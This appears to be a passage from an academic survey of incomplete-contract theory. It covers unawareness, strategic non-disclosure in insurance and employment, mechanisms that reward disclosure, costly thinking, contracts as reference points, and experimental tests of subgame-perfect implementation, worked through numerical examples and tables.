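The problem remains without necessitation. If people who know a fact also know everything that follows from it, then anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much weaker requirement, that people know trivial truths, such as "it will rain or it won't," about whatever they are aware of. Under that requirement, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything. This is because the standard model identifies a statement with the set of states in which it is true. "It will rain or it won't" and "the regulation applies or it doesn't" are both true in every state, so in the model they are the same fact.

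Rathke (2023) defends the standard model in *On the state-space model of unawareness*. He argues that an unaware person violates necessitation anyway, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model, and he proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. But because of the second result, any such revision must reject either one of the axioms or the requirement about trivial truths.

Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to the standard model's use of the same states as both the economist's and the person's descriptions of how the world might be. Someone who is unaware of a possibility should have less complete descriptions than the economist's. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, therefore replaced the single set of states with several. For Zhao's investor, the richest set has four states, which combine rain or no rain with revolution or no revolution.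 A poorer set contains only "rain" and "no rain." When there is both rain and a revolution, the unaware investor thinks in terms of the poorer set. The statement "there is a revolution" is neither true nor false in that set, because its states don't describe revolutions.

The contradiction then disappears. "He does not know that he is unaware of a revolution" is no longer true in every state, because it cannot be expressed in the poorer set. He can still know every trivial truth about the weather. The model also works for several people with different awareness, which a theory of contracts needs.

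Maskin and Tirole used a single set of states that both parties understand, and Dekel and colleagues proved that such a model cannot represent unawareness. The theorem therefore doesn't cover unawareness, and none of this shows that Maskin and Tirole made a mistake. In the layered model, one party's list of possible payoffs may lack an entry that the other's contains, and a number-based contract can't assign a number to a payoff that neither party has thought of.

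### Revising beliefs after a surprise

Once people learn of a new possibility, they have to decide how likely it is. They can use Bayes's rule to revise their beliefs when they rule out a possibility, but not when they add one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a theory called "reverse Bayesianism," in which the old possibilities keep their relative odds. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 75% chance that her next insurance claim will be for fire and a 25% chance that it will be for a burst pipe. She then learns that floods can happen and assigns them a probability of 20%. The probability of fire falls to 60% and that of a burst pipe to 20%, so fire is still three times as likely as a burst pipe.

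The rule does not specify how she should arrive at the 20%. If she learned about floods from a company that sells flood insurance, she also has to ask why it told her.

Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect surprises and have beliefs about the likelihood of surprises. Such a party can estimate the overall probability of "something new", but a number-based contract requires much more, because the party must list the possible payoffs.

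### What an insurer chooses to mention

Filiz-Ozbay applies these ideas to a homeowner and an insurer. The insurer knows every possible loss, but the homeowner knows only some of them and doesn't suspect that the insurer knows more. When the insurer offers a policy, the homeowner becomes aware of any loss it mentions. She then assigns the new loss a probability, without changing the relative odds of the losses she already knew about.

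In Filiz-Ozbay's numerical example, a house is worth 1,000 and will certainly suffer damage, which will be 100 with probability 99% and 900 with probability 1%. The owner's utility is the square root of her wealth. She is aware only of the smaller loss, so she expects to lose exactly 100 and will pay up to 100 to insure against it. If the insurer sells her that policy for 100 without mentioning the larger loss, he pays out 99 on average and earns 1. If the larger loss occurs, the policy pays her nothing, and the 900 loss and the 100 premium together take all her wealth.

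He could instead mention the larger loss and cover both. If she then gives it a probability q, the most she will pay is

1,000 − (30 − 20q)² = 100 + 1,200q − 400q².

His true expected payout is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 900 = 108, whatever she believes.

| What the insurer does | Her probability of losing 900 | Highest premium | His expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | She has not thought of it | 100 | 1 |
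| Covers both losses | 0.5% | 105.99 | −2.01 |
| Covers both losses | 1%, the true figure | 111.96 | 3.96 |
| Covers both losses | 99% | 895.96 | 787.96 |

The insurer therefore does better by staying silent only if the buyer would underestimate the danger after hearing of it. With full cover, he gains by mentioning the larger loss if she would assign it a probability above about 0.75%. Filiz-Ozbay proves that an equilibrium always exists in which the insurer tells the buyer nothing new, but this example also has one in which he frightens her into paying 895.96.

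A buyer who believed the 99% should wonder why the insurer told her about the loss, since by her reckoning he could have earned 99 by staying silent and earns only 3.96 from the policy he offered. Filiz-Ozbay therefore also considers a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the buyer must believe that the insurer's offer is his most profitable one. This rules out the 99%, but it is still a weak test. If she believes the probability of the loss is q, she calculates that full cover earns him 400q(1 − q) and silence earns him 100q, so full cover looks more profitable for him than silence at any q below 75%. In another of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, with losses of 8.79 and 9, every equilibrium that passes the stricter test leaves the buyer unaware of the larger loss, even though its probability is 99%.

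Competition helps the buyer. With several equally well-informed insurers, there is always an equilibrium in which each offers full cover of every loss at cost, which is 108 in this example. If none of them mentioned a loss as large as 900, one could attract the buyer by mentioning it.

Filiz-Ozbay presents the model as free from the inconsistency that Maskin and Tirole found, because a buyer who can't conceive of an event also leaves its payoff out of her calculations. But this depends on what she is unaware of. Filiz-Ozbay acknowledges that real buyers may be unaware of some causes of damage but not of the possible amounts, which are only numbers. A buyer who knows that she could lose 900 can ask for a policy that covers damage from any cause, so she can insure against a tsunami without describing one. This is the case that Maskin and Tirole had in mind. The homeowner in the example is worse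 off because she has never considered that she could lose 900.

A general clause can't warn her either. If the policy excludes anything it doesn't list, she thinks it excludes nothing. The law offers such buyers some protection, since courts tend to read ambiguous terms against whoever drafted them. *Object-based unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2022) uses a model of unawareness to justify that rule.

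### Employers who know more than their workers

*Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster 2012) adds hidden effort. A firm's owner wants to hire a manager. One of the firm's products might harm consumers and force a recall, which is less likely if the manager works hard. The manager has never thought of a recall, and the owner must decide whether to mention it.

If the owner doesn't mention the possibility of a recall, he can write a contract that pays the manager the minimum if there is one. She ignores that possibility when she decides whether to take the job, so on average she accepts less than she could get elsewhere. The more likely a recall is, the stronger his reason to stay silent. But if he does mention it, he can make her pay depend on whether a recall happens, which makes it cheaper to motivate her because a recall is evidence of low effort. Auster concludes that the owner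 will reveal events that are unlikely but very informative about effort, and keep quiet about likely events that are less informative.

The manager usually has no reason to be suspicious, because the contract is the best one for the owner given everything the manager knows about. Competition again favours disclosure, because if several owners compete for her and their profits become small enough, one can win her over by revealing another event.

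Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, study workers who are unaware of their own options. An employee may keep her tools in good condition out of habit, without considering doing less. If the employer writes a clause about maintenance, she realises she has a choice, and the employer must then pay her to make the one he wants. He therefore leaves the clause out if her habit is close enough to what he wants, and otherwise explains the choice and pays for performance.

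The best contract also depends on how many workers are unaware that they could shirk. Those who know will take advantage of weak incentives. If few workers are unaware, employers write explicit contracts that make everyone aware. If many are, employers write vague contracts that keep them unaware. Von Thadden and Zhao suggest that an organisation can therefore switch from one pattern to the other, and that the financial industry did so in the late 1980s and 1990s.

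These three models explain gaps in contracts very differently from the older literature. The insurer could describe the larger loss in a few words, and the employer could easily write a clause about maintenance, but each finds leaving it out more profitable.

### Events that no finite description captures

Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli modelled the opposite case in 2006, in which both parties know an event's probability and consequences but cannot describe it. Any finite description leaves out features that significantly affect their expected utilities, so lengthening the contract doesn't bring them arbitrarily close to the right one. The result requires unusual mathematics, including probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many events but not over infinitely many.

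This model defines "indescribable" precisely, and it is a fairer test of Maskin and Tirole than the models of unawareness because the parties can forecast their payoffs. In its insurance problem, two parties want to share a risk. Welfare neutrality can fail in such a setting, as it does in Maskin and Tirole's example of opposite shocks, so Maskin and Tirole had already allowed for the kind of loss these parties suffer.

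Anderlini and colleagues model how a court could respond to such events. A risk-averse seller and a risk-neutral buyer sign a contract that leaves out some risky contingencies. The court can recognise afterwards that one of these has occurred, and can cancel the contract so that the parties bargain afresh. The possibility of cancellation insures the seller against a ruinous cost, but it weakens the incentive to invest because neither party can count on the agreed terms. In the model, the best rule is to cancel only when the unforeseen event imposes a large risk.

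American courts already do something similar. In one case, the government cancelled a company's contract to harvest timber on government land after a fire on adjacent property, and the court upheld the cancellation. The court asked whether the parties had actually considered the loss of the forest's ability to regenerate, rather than whether they should have. A court that works this way needs neither a description written in advance nor a message game, but it must be good at recognising surprises.

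### When neither party sees it coming

None of these results contradicts the theorem, because each model drops at least one of the theorem's conditions. In Filiz-Ozbay's and Auster's models, the parties have different lists of possible payoffs. Von Thadden and Zhao's worker can predict her utility but doesn't know that she has a choice of effort. The models do contradict Tirole's broader statement that for rational parties contingencies are "never unforeseen," since their homeowners and managers reason correctly about everything they have thought of and are still surprised.

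The parties might also be unaware of the same thing. They then agree about everything when they sign, and neither exploits the other, but the mechanism can still fail. Take the seller and buyer who expect their good to be worth 90 and cost 12. Their contract sets a price of v + c − 43 and fines of 100 and 200. Suppose the good has a use neither imagined, which makes it worth 500.

The formula still gives a price, 500 + 12 − 43 = 469, but the fines are now too small to deter a false challenge. At that price, the buyer gains only 31. If he falsely challenges the seller's report of her cost, she pays him 100, and he offers to buy the good for 13. She accepts, as an honest seller would, so his challenge fails and he pays 200 to the outsider. He ends up with 500 − 13 + 100 − 200 = 387, and the seller ends up with −99.

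False challenges become profitable for him once the good is worth more than about 143. Larger fines would have prevented this, but the parties chose fines to match the payoffs they could imagine. They could set enormous fines to be safe, if both could afford to pay them. So for this mechanism to work, the parties need an upper limit on the stakes, though not an exact list of payoffs.

### Paying people to speak up

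If one party knows of a possibility that the others have missed, a better procedure might get that party to reveal it. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, show how this can work and why an ordinary auction fails. Two bidders compete for an object in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The object is worth 2 to the first bidder and 3 to the second, but the second thinks it is worth 1 because she is unaware of one of its features. The first bidder knows about the feature. If he keeps quiet, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1, but if he tells her, she outbids him and he gains nothing. He therefore keeps quiet, and the object goes to the bidder to whom it is worth less.

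In Pram and Schipper's mechanism, the participants first report what they know, including any considerations that affect their costs or values. A mediator combines the reports and tells everyone about every consideration raised. The participants then revise their reports, and the process continues until nobody has anything to add. In one example, a firm that has thought of items *a* and *b* offers to do a project for 64, and a rival that has thought of *b* and *c* offers to do it for 67. Once both have priced all three items, their costs are 80 and 86.

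The final payments work like those in a second-price auction, so nobody gains by misstating a cost or value. If one participant was the first to raise everything in the final list, the others also pay that participant a bonus. In the auction, a bonus of 1 would make up for what the first bidder loses by speaking. Since nobody knows the values beforehand, the mechanism sets the bonus at the largest loss that speaking up could cause. Paying people for the benefit their disclosure brings to the group would not work, because someone can lose by disclosing a fact that turns out not to change the outcome.

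Pram and Schipper prove that honest and full reporting is then the best strategy at every stage, whatever the others do. The result is efficient given everything the participants collectively know. The proof relies on people being able to hide their awareness but not fake it, since nobody can describe a consideration that has never occurred to them. The organiser doesn't need to be aware of the possible outcomes in advance. She only has to commit to choosing whichever outcome proves efficient once everyone has reported. A version of the mechanism never runs a deficit, so Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies do not excuse cost overruns.

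Participants may still regret taking part. In one example, a bidder expects neither to win nor to pay anything. Another participant then reveals something that makes the object worth 2 to the bidder. She wins it and pays 1, but she also owes a bonus of 2, so she loses 1. Someone who suspects that others know more might refuse to join. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem in a version for procurement, in which the buyer pays the bonus. The basic mechanism also rewards people for raising considerations that affect nobody's values, which Pram and Schipper address in their supplementary appendix.

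Other recent work suggests that simpler contracts often don't bring out what people know. Francetich and Schipper (2020), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who is unaware of events that affect a supplier's costs. Only some suppliers have a reason to tell her, so a supplier who does also reveals something about himself. According to Pram and Schipper, a 2025 revision of that paper shows that the usual menu of contracts may not give suppliers enough reason to reveal what they know. Auster and Pavoni (2021), in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, likewise find conditions under which an adviser prefers to leave the person he advises unaware of some options.

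Piermont (2023) is more optimistic in *Iterated Revelation*. In the model, an expert reveals new possibilities in steps, and after each step the decision maker proposes a new contract, which the expert can accept or reject. This process can produce efficient outcomes.

These procedures can reveal only what at least one participant already knows. They might have helped the power plant if the mine's owner had known about the ash, but in Hart's story neither owner had thought of it. Pram and Schipper also leave out investments the parties make before the facts are known, so their result doesn't show that the parties would invest efficiently.

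## Costly thinking and imperfect rationality as the source of gaps

In the models of unawareness, homeowners and managers reason effortlessly about everything that has occurred to them. Real parties may also miss a contingency because looking for it would take too long. For example, the owner of Hart's power plant could reasonably have decided that hiring an engineer to study everything that might go wrong with coal wasn't worth the fee.

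In his 1999 survey, Tirole noted a tension between the transaction costs that economists cite to explain gaps in contracts and the full rationality their models assume. He wrote that breakthroughs in modelling both transaction costs and bounded rationality were "eagerly awaited," and he and Maskin had made a similar appeal in their joint paper. Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's idea that people can gather and process only so much information, so they rely on rules of thumb.

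### The cost of writing

The simplest approach is to assume that each contingency in a contract adds a fixed cost, as Ronald Dye did in a 1985 model. The parties then leave out the contingencies that matter least. Hart and Bengt Holmström objected that a single clause can cover many contingencies at little cost. A promise to keep a wage constant after inflation takes one sentence, but it specifies a different payment for every possible price level, so in Dye's model it would be infinitely expensive.

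Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi partly answered this objection in 2002 by modelling the language of the contract and assuming that each basic sentence costs something to write. The parties in their model can shorten the contract by making a duty rigid, so that it doesn't vary with events, or by leaving one party discretion over what to do.

Neither model explains how the parties come to know what they might write. The economist Benjamin Klein calls the cost of writing a contract "ink costs" and the cost of working out its consequences "search costs." Search costs are probably larger in most important deals, and *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) is about them.

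### Paying to find the flaw

In Tirole's model, a buyer and a seller can sign a contract for a standard design. They know it may turn out to be wrong for the buyer, but they don't know what the right design would be. Before signing, the buyer can put effort into thinking about it. The more effort he puts in, the more likely he is to find the flaw, if there is one.

Suppose a hospital orders a standard records system that costs the supplier 40 to make. There is an even chance that the system suits the hospital, in which case it is worth 100. Otherwise it lacks a feature the hospital needs and is worth only 52. Including the feature from the start would cost nothing extra, but adding it after delivery costs the supplier 8. To have a chance b of finding a flaw that exists, the hospital must spend 10b² on thinking. The two sides split all gains equally, both before signing and afterwards. (The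 numbers are invented.)

If the hospital discovers the missing feature only after delivery, it has to bargain with the supplier to add it. The addition is worth 48 and costs 8, so the hospital pays 28 and the supplier makes a profit of 20. Both sides expect this hold-up when they agree on the original price, so the supplier sells the standard system at a discount.

In equilibrium, the hospital spends 2.5 and has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that exists. If it finds nothing, the chance that the standard system is wrong falls from one half to one third, and the two sides agree on a price of 62. If the hospital finds the flaw, it orders the right system for 70. When there is a flaw, the outcome depends on whether the hospital finds it in time:

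| When the standard system is wrong | Hospital, before the cost of thinking | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital finds the flaw before signing | 30 | 30 |
| The hospital finds out after delivery | 10 | 42 |

Finding the flaw early is worth 20 to the hospital. Only 8 of this is a real saving, the avoided cost of the late addition. The other 12 is a transfer from the supplier, but the hospital counts all 20 when it decides how hard to think. Since there is a flaw half the time, raising b, the chance of finding it, brings the hospital 10 per unit. The hospital therefore raises b until the marginal cost, 20b, is also 10, which gives a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The two sides together gain only 4 per unit, so the efficient chance is 20%.

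| Chance of finding a flaw | Cost of thinking | Expected cost of late additions | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 56 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 3.2 | 56.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 55.5 |

Here, the pair would have been better off if the hospital had not thought at all. Tirole calls such a contract too complete, because he measures completeness by how unlikely the parties are to need to change the design later.

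The hospital bears the whole cost of thinking and would gain if the supplier believed its promise not to think. The price would then fall to 58, and the hospital would expect 28 instead of 26.5. But at that price the hospital would still gain 16 by finding a flaw, so it would secretly break its promise. Tirole remarks that a buyer would ideally be bright without seeming so. A supplier who expects the hospital to think charges more, and the higher price makes thinking even more worthwhile.

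Contracts can also be too incomplete in this model. If changing a design late costs almost as much as living with the wrong one, the seller can extort little, and most of the benefit of finding the flaw is a real saving. The seller shares that saving through the price, so the buyer has too little reason to look.

### Who looks for what

The supplier could look for the flaw too, but it has no reason to. It would earn 30 if it found the missing feature and mentioned it, but it earns 42 by keeping quiet. Tirole concludes that each party tends to search for bad news about its own position. A seller may also search for unexpected benefits to the buyer, because these justify a higher price.

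The hospital can't solve the problem by inviting several suppliers to compete. Competition lowers the price, but the winner can still charge for late changes, so in Tirole's model the hospital thinks just as hard as before. The suppliers may start thinking too, because they now bid below cost in the hope of making up the difference later, and so want to know whether there will be anything to fix.

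Trust works better, because if the hospital knows that the supplier will charge only the 8 that a late addition costs, it spends much less on thinking, and its chance of finding the flaw falls from 50% to about 15%. Business people told the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay in the early 1960s that they settled problems over the telephone and avoided reading contract clauses to each other. Economists usually infer that firms rely on trust because their contracts have gaps. Tirole argues that trust also causes gaps, since firms that trust each other have less reason to fill them. He makes the same argument about short contracts and about firms that buy their suppliers.

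Detailed contracts can be expensive to make. Tirole reports that negotiating the public-private deal for the London Underground cost £180 million, not counting what the bidders spent. For similar deals in Britain's National Health Service, outside advisers alone cost an average of 3.7% of the capital value. These figures don't measure how much of the effort was wasteful, because some of it will have prevented costly mistakes.

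### Could a cleverer contract stop the waste?

The hospital and the supplier know what every outcome would be worth. They lack only a description of the right system, which is the situation Maskin and Tirole's theorem covers. They might therefore sign a contract that fixes how they will divide the gain from any later change. If the supplier got none of that gain, the hospital would not fear hold-up and would think roughly as little as it does when it trusts the supplier.

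Tirole accepts that such contracts may be possible, but he gives reasons for leaving the seller a share. The seller may have to help invent the solution, or may need a reward for other investments that improve the product. The buyer might also spoil a sound design. For example, the hospital might save money by not training its staff, and then demand a cheap modification. Once the system needs changing, each side's preferences are the same whether the hospital spoiled it or the design was wrong from the start. The two cases are equivalent states in Maskin and Tirole's sense, so no mechanism can treat them differently. A contract that makes it cheap for the hospital to change a design that was wrong from the start therefore also makes it cheap to change one the hospital spoiled through carelessness.

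The model also limits what a party can earn from a discovery. As soon as the hospital names the missing feature, the supplier knows that the standard system is wrong. The hospital therefore can't sell the information before revealing it, just as an inventor can't easily charge for a secret that the customer must hear to value.

Tirole adds that thinking through the alternatives takes effort even after the state is known. His theorem with Maskin leaves out this effort, though Segal's extension to costly descriptions allows for something similar.

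### Good enough for now

Thinking also takes time, and a party who is still thinking can't start work. Patrick Bolton and Antoine Faure-Grimaud's *Satisficing Contracts* models this delay. "Satisficing" is Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The parties in the model know which actions will be available, but are unsure what a risky one will pay compared with a safe one. They can work this out before they begin, or leave it open and agree on who will decide.

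Suppose two partners want to open a shop. There is a one-in-four chance that they will later have to decide whether to expand. Thinking this through now would delay the opening and cost each of them 5. If they wait, the delay will cost each of them 10 if the question comes up and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 on average. If they agreed about everything else, they would open at once.

But one partner is cautious and expects to lose another 16 if her eager partner makes the decision. Waiting then costs her 6.5 on average, so she insists on settling the question first. In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, as Tirole describes it, the impatient party cannot pay the other to hurry, but he can give her control. If her decision would cost him 6 more than one they made together now, waiting costs him 4 on average and her 2.5. Both prefer this to losing 5, so they open the shop and leave the decision to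 her.

Unlike Grossman and Hart's theory, this account explains control rights without relying on indescribability. The partners could describe the expansion, but they prefer to postpone thinking about it.

Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, like Tirole, find that conflicts of interest can make contracts too complete. If the eager partner had to keep control, for instance because only he understood the business, the cautious partner would insist on settling the question first. That would cost them 10 in total, whereas opening at once would cost at most 9.

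### Preferring not to plan

If thinking is costly, people should dislike making plans they may never need. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) turns this idea into a theory of choice. In its example, a coin toss will decide whether someone eats at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or at a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait for the result and then choose one dish. Ergin and Sarver call a preference for waiting an aversion to contingent planning.

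Suppose that at each restaurant one dish is worth 10 to her and the other nothing, and that working out which is which costs her 2 per restaurant. If she waits for the toss, she thinks about one menu and ends up with 8. If she has to plan first, she does best to think about both menus, which leaves her with 6. If thinking costs 3 per menu, she still gets 7 by waiting, but if she has to plan first, she does best to pick dishes at random. Thinking about a menu gains her 5 on average if the toss picks that restaurant and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain is 2.5, which is less than the cost.

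A complete contract is like a plan for every menu, and the unlikely menus are the least worth thinking about. If the steak restaurant had only a 5% chance of coming up, thinking about steak in advance would be worth no more than 0.25. The comparison is limited because a buyer who waits may face hold-up, while the diner loses nothing by waiting.

Ergin and Sarver proved that if a person's choices among menus satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to contingent planning, she chooses as if the value of a menu A were

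V(A) = max over G of { E[ the best expected utility available in A, given G ] − c(G) }.

Here G is a way of thinking about her tastes, and c(G) is its cost. She picks the way of thinking whose benefit most exceeds its cost, then picks the best item given what she has learned. Another axiom ensures that thinking only informs her about her tastes and doesn't make her more optimistic. A version of the theory replaces the cost with a fixed limit on thinking time.

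A person's choices among menus reveal how each way of thinking distributes her possible later tastes, and what it costs, up to the choice of units. They don't reveal exactly what goes on in her mind. An economist can therefore compare two people's costs of thinking without asking them. If the two rank all single items the same way, the one with the lower cost will be more willing to keep a menu when offered a fixed item instead.

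### How rational must someone be to stop thinking at the right point?

Models of costly thinking seem to assume less about people's abilities than the irrelevance theorem does, but the parties in them still forecast a lot. The hospital has never thought of the missing feature, yet it knows that there is an even chance of a flaw, that the flaw would cost it 48, and that the supplier could fix it for 8. It must also know how quickly further thought would improve its chances. Someone like Filiz-Ozbay's homeowner, who has never considered that she could lose 900, can't decide how much to spend on looking for that possibility.

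Choosing how long to think also takes thought, and so does choosing how long to spend on that choice. Economists call this the infinite-regress problem. Ergin and Sarver offer an "as if" solution. If someone's choices satisfy their axioms, an economist can describe her as weighing the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes, whether or not she ever makes that calculation. This works well for predicting such a person's choices, but it gives no reason to believe that people who negotiate complicated contracts satisfy the axioms.

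In practice, the forecasts may still be easier to make than those the theorem requires. A lawyer who has handled two hundred orders for records systems may know roughly how often the standard form fails and what the failures cost, which is enough to decide whether another week of work is worthwhile. Writing a number-based contract requires knowing the payoffs from every action in every state, and both parties must understand a game of challenges that they hope never to play. It is much easier to learn the lawyer's averages from similar deals than to learn all those payoffs. For a product unlike any before it, there is little experience on which to base either kind of forecast.

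The position is therefore strongest as an objection to the theorem's assumption that thinking is free. It explains why people leave gaps even if they forecast payoffs. But it gives little support to the common complaint that contracts are worse because people can't foresee enough, since the hospital in the example would do better if it tried to foresee less.

People may also misjudge how much to think, and none of these models allows for that. Tirole suggested in 1999 that simple arrangements such as ownership, authority and patents may be popular because they don't go badly wrong when people make mistakes. People can also apply what they learn about such arrangements in one setting to another. He noted that making this precise would require a theory of bounded rationality.

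### Feeling entitled

According to Pei (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts: Foundations and Applications*, Hart and Moore eventually took a different approach, partly because the earlier models had weak foundations and partly because those models could not explain how large firms organise themselves. If people can bargain over every decision at no cost, it is hard to see why it matters who gives the orders.

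Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, assume that a contract shapes what the parties feel entitled to. In the simplest version, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party who gets less feels short-changed and retaliates by "shading", performing worse in ways that no court can punish. A supplier might answer calls slowly or stop pointing out small problems.

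A made-up example shows why this can make a rigid contract attractive. A good is usually worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 20. One time in five, demand is weak and the good is worth only 60. Also one time in five, materials are scarce and the good costs the seller 90. Either party can refuse to trade, and they don't renegotiate. No single price works in every state, because the buyer won't pay more than 60 when demand is weak and the seller won't accept less than 90 when materials are scarce.

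With a fixed price of 60, the parties don't trade when materials are scarce, which costs them 2 on average. They could ensure that they always trade by allowing any price from 60 to 90. But in the usual state the buyer then feels entitled to pay 60 and the seller to receive 90. Their disappointments add up to 30 at any price in this range. At 75, for example, each is disappointed by 15. Suppose that each shades enough to cost the other a quarter of his or her own disappointment.

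| What the contract allows | Average loss from missed trades | Average loss from shading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price of 60 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Any price from 60 to 90 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Any price they can agree on | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

Without shading, the flexible contracts would be better. The result depends on how strongly people retaliate. If they imposed losses on each other equal to a tenth of their disappointment instead of a quarter, the range from 60 to 90 would cost only 1.8 and would be better than the fixed price.

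Under the theory, parties have a reason to sign long-term contracts even if neither has to make an investment that needs protecting. Hart and Moore also use it to explain employment contracts that fix the wage in advance and let the employer choose the task.

Hart and Moore's account also provides an objection to Maskin and Tirole's mechanisms that has nothing to do with foresight. A message game works by making many outcomes possible, and each outcome gives somebody something to feel deprived of. In the earlier example with fines of 100 and 200, the seller could end up with anything from −23 to 168, depending on the announcements. If she compares her 47 with the 168, she has a lot to resent. Hart and Moore's parties can forecast every payoff and their own resentment, so the theorem's assumption about foresight may hold while its conclusion fails. But this objection requires people to feel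 entitled to outcomes they never expected, which is a stronger assumption than resentment over a price.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory in *Contracts as Reference Points*, an experiment in which people traded under uncertainty. Flexible contracts would have been better under standard assumptions, but they led to significant shading, while rigid contracts led to much less. This is direct evidence for the trade-off between rigidity and flexibility. However, Fehr and colleagues compared rigid contracts with flexible ones, and a message game that ends in a single predictable price might provoke less resentment than an open range of prices.

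The theory may also explain gaps that take no thought to fill. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, point out that contracts often omit events the parties could easily foresee and describe. They conclude that transaction costs and bounded rationality "cannot be a total explanation." In their account, a clause about one event leaves less to argue about if that event occurs, but its terms also become a reference point for events the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a caterer's contract sets a generous price for extra guests at a wedding. If the couple later wants a different menu, the caterer may feel entitled to an equally generous price for that, and the couple may disagree. They might have agreed on a price for the new menu more easily if the contract had not set one for extra guests.

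## Whether people play the mechanisms as the theory predicts

The mechanisms behind the irrelevance theorem keep people honest through the threat of challenges that should never take place. A truthful buyer has to trust the seller not to challenge him, and a seller who catches a lie has to trust the buyer to respond to her challenge in his own financial interest. Experimenters have found that many people lack this trust, and that the sellers are often right to lack it. Theorists had already found a weakness that affects even perfectly rational players.

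### A slight doubt about the value

The theorem assumes that both parties learn the state exactly and that each knows the other has learned it. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved that with arbitrarily small doubts about the state, Moore and Repullo's mechanism no longer produces even approximately truthful reports.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, give a short example. A good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal chances, and costs the seller nothing. The parties want to trade at half its value. The buyer therefore reports the value and pays half of what he reports, unless the seller challenges him. After a challenge, the contract works as follows:

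1. The buyer pays a fine of 25.
2. He may buy the good for 75 if he reported 70, or for 25 if he reported 20.
3. If he buys, the seller receives his fine as well as the price. If he refuses, there is no trade and she also pays 25.

The mechanism works if the buyer and seller both know the good's value. Suppose the buyer reports 20 for a good worth 70. The seller challenges him, knowing that he will then buy it for 25. The challenge costs the buyer another 25, so he ends up with 70 − 25 − 25 = 20, whereas he would have earned 35 by telling the truth.

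Now suppose each party sees a separate signal of the value, and each signal is wrong 1% of the time. The buyer sees a low signal and honestly reports 20, but the seller challenges him. If he expects her to be truthful too, he concludes that she saw a high signal. One of the signals must be wrong, and his is as likely to be wrong as hers. He therefore expects the good to be worth 45 on average and buys it for 25. But then a seller who also saw a low signal would gain by challenging him, since she would collect 50 instead of 10, so truth-telling by both is not an equilibrium.

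Better signals don't solve the problem. If each signal is wrong with probability ε, the chance that the good is worth 70 and only the buyer's signal is wrong is ½ε(1 − ε), the same as the chance that it is worth 20 and only the seller's signal is wrong. Reducing ε therefore makes disagreements rarer but leaves the average value after one at 45.

The general result concerns rules that violate Maskin monotonicity. Suppose a rule picks an outcome in one state, and that outcome doesn't fall in anyone's ranking of the alternatives in a second state. A Maskin-monotonic rule must pick it in the second state too. When the good is worth 20, the parties want to trade at 10. When it is worth 70, trading at 10 is still as good for the seller, relative to no trade, and is better for the buyer, so a monotonic rule would have to keep the price at 10. Any price that rises with the value violates the condition,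 including the price v + c − 43 that rewarded the seller for her research in the earlier example. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues show that if a mechanism with several stages carries out such a rule, it also has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubts. They add that outside options can improve efficiency when information is imperfect, and that owning an asset can provide such an option. This restores some of the importance that ownership lost under the irrelevance theorem.

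*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only doubts that fit this pattern. In the example, the buyer would then be certain of the good's value to him, and a challenge could not change his mind. If the seller's signal is wrong 5% of the time, a buyer who values the good at 70 lies less than 5% of the time in equilibrium, and this rate falls to zero as her signal improves. The harm from a slight doubt therefore depends on whether the buyer can learn about his own value from the seller, as he often can if she has just invented the good.

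### Lying to play safe

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play this game for money in 2009, with the same values, prices and fines. Each student played 20 rounds as either a buyer or a seller, with changing partners. In ten of the rounds, the signals were always right. In the other ten, they were wrong 5% of the time in half the sessions and 10% of the time in the others.

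| | Signals always right | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who report 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenge a report of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenge a report of 20 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who reported 20 and buy after a challenge | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

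Even when the signals were always right, buyers lied about a valuable good almost a third of the time. But both sides handled challenges much as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged nearly all lies and only about 4% of truthful reports of 70, and buyers who had lied accepted the resulting offer over 90% of the time. Lying therefore usually left the buyer worse off than telling the truth would have.

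Many buyers misjudged how sellers would respond to their reports. In later sessions with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues paid participants for accurate predictions. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge a truthful report of 70 about 30% of the time and a lie 59% of the time, but the actual rates were 9% and 85%. At the actual rates, a buyer would earn an average of 29.5 by telling the truth and 26 by lying. At the rates buyers expected, telling the truth would earn only 16.8 and lying would earn 36.5.

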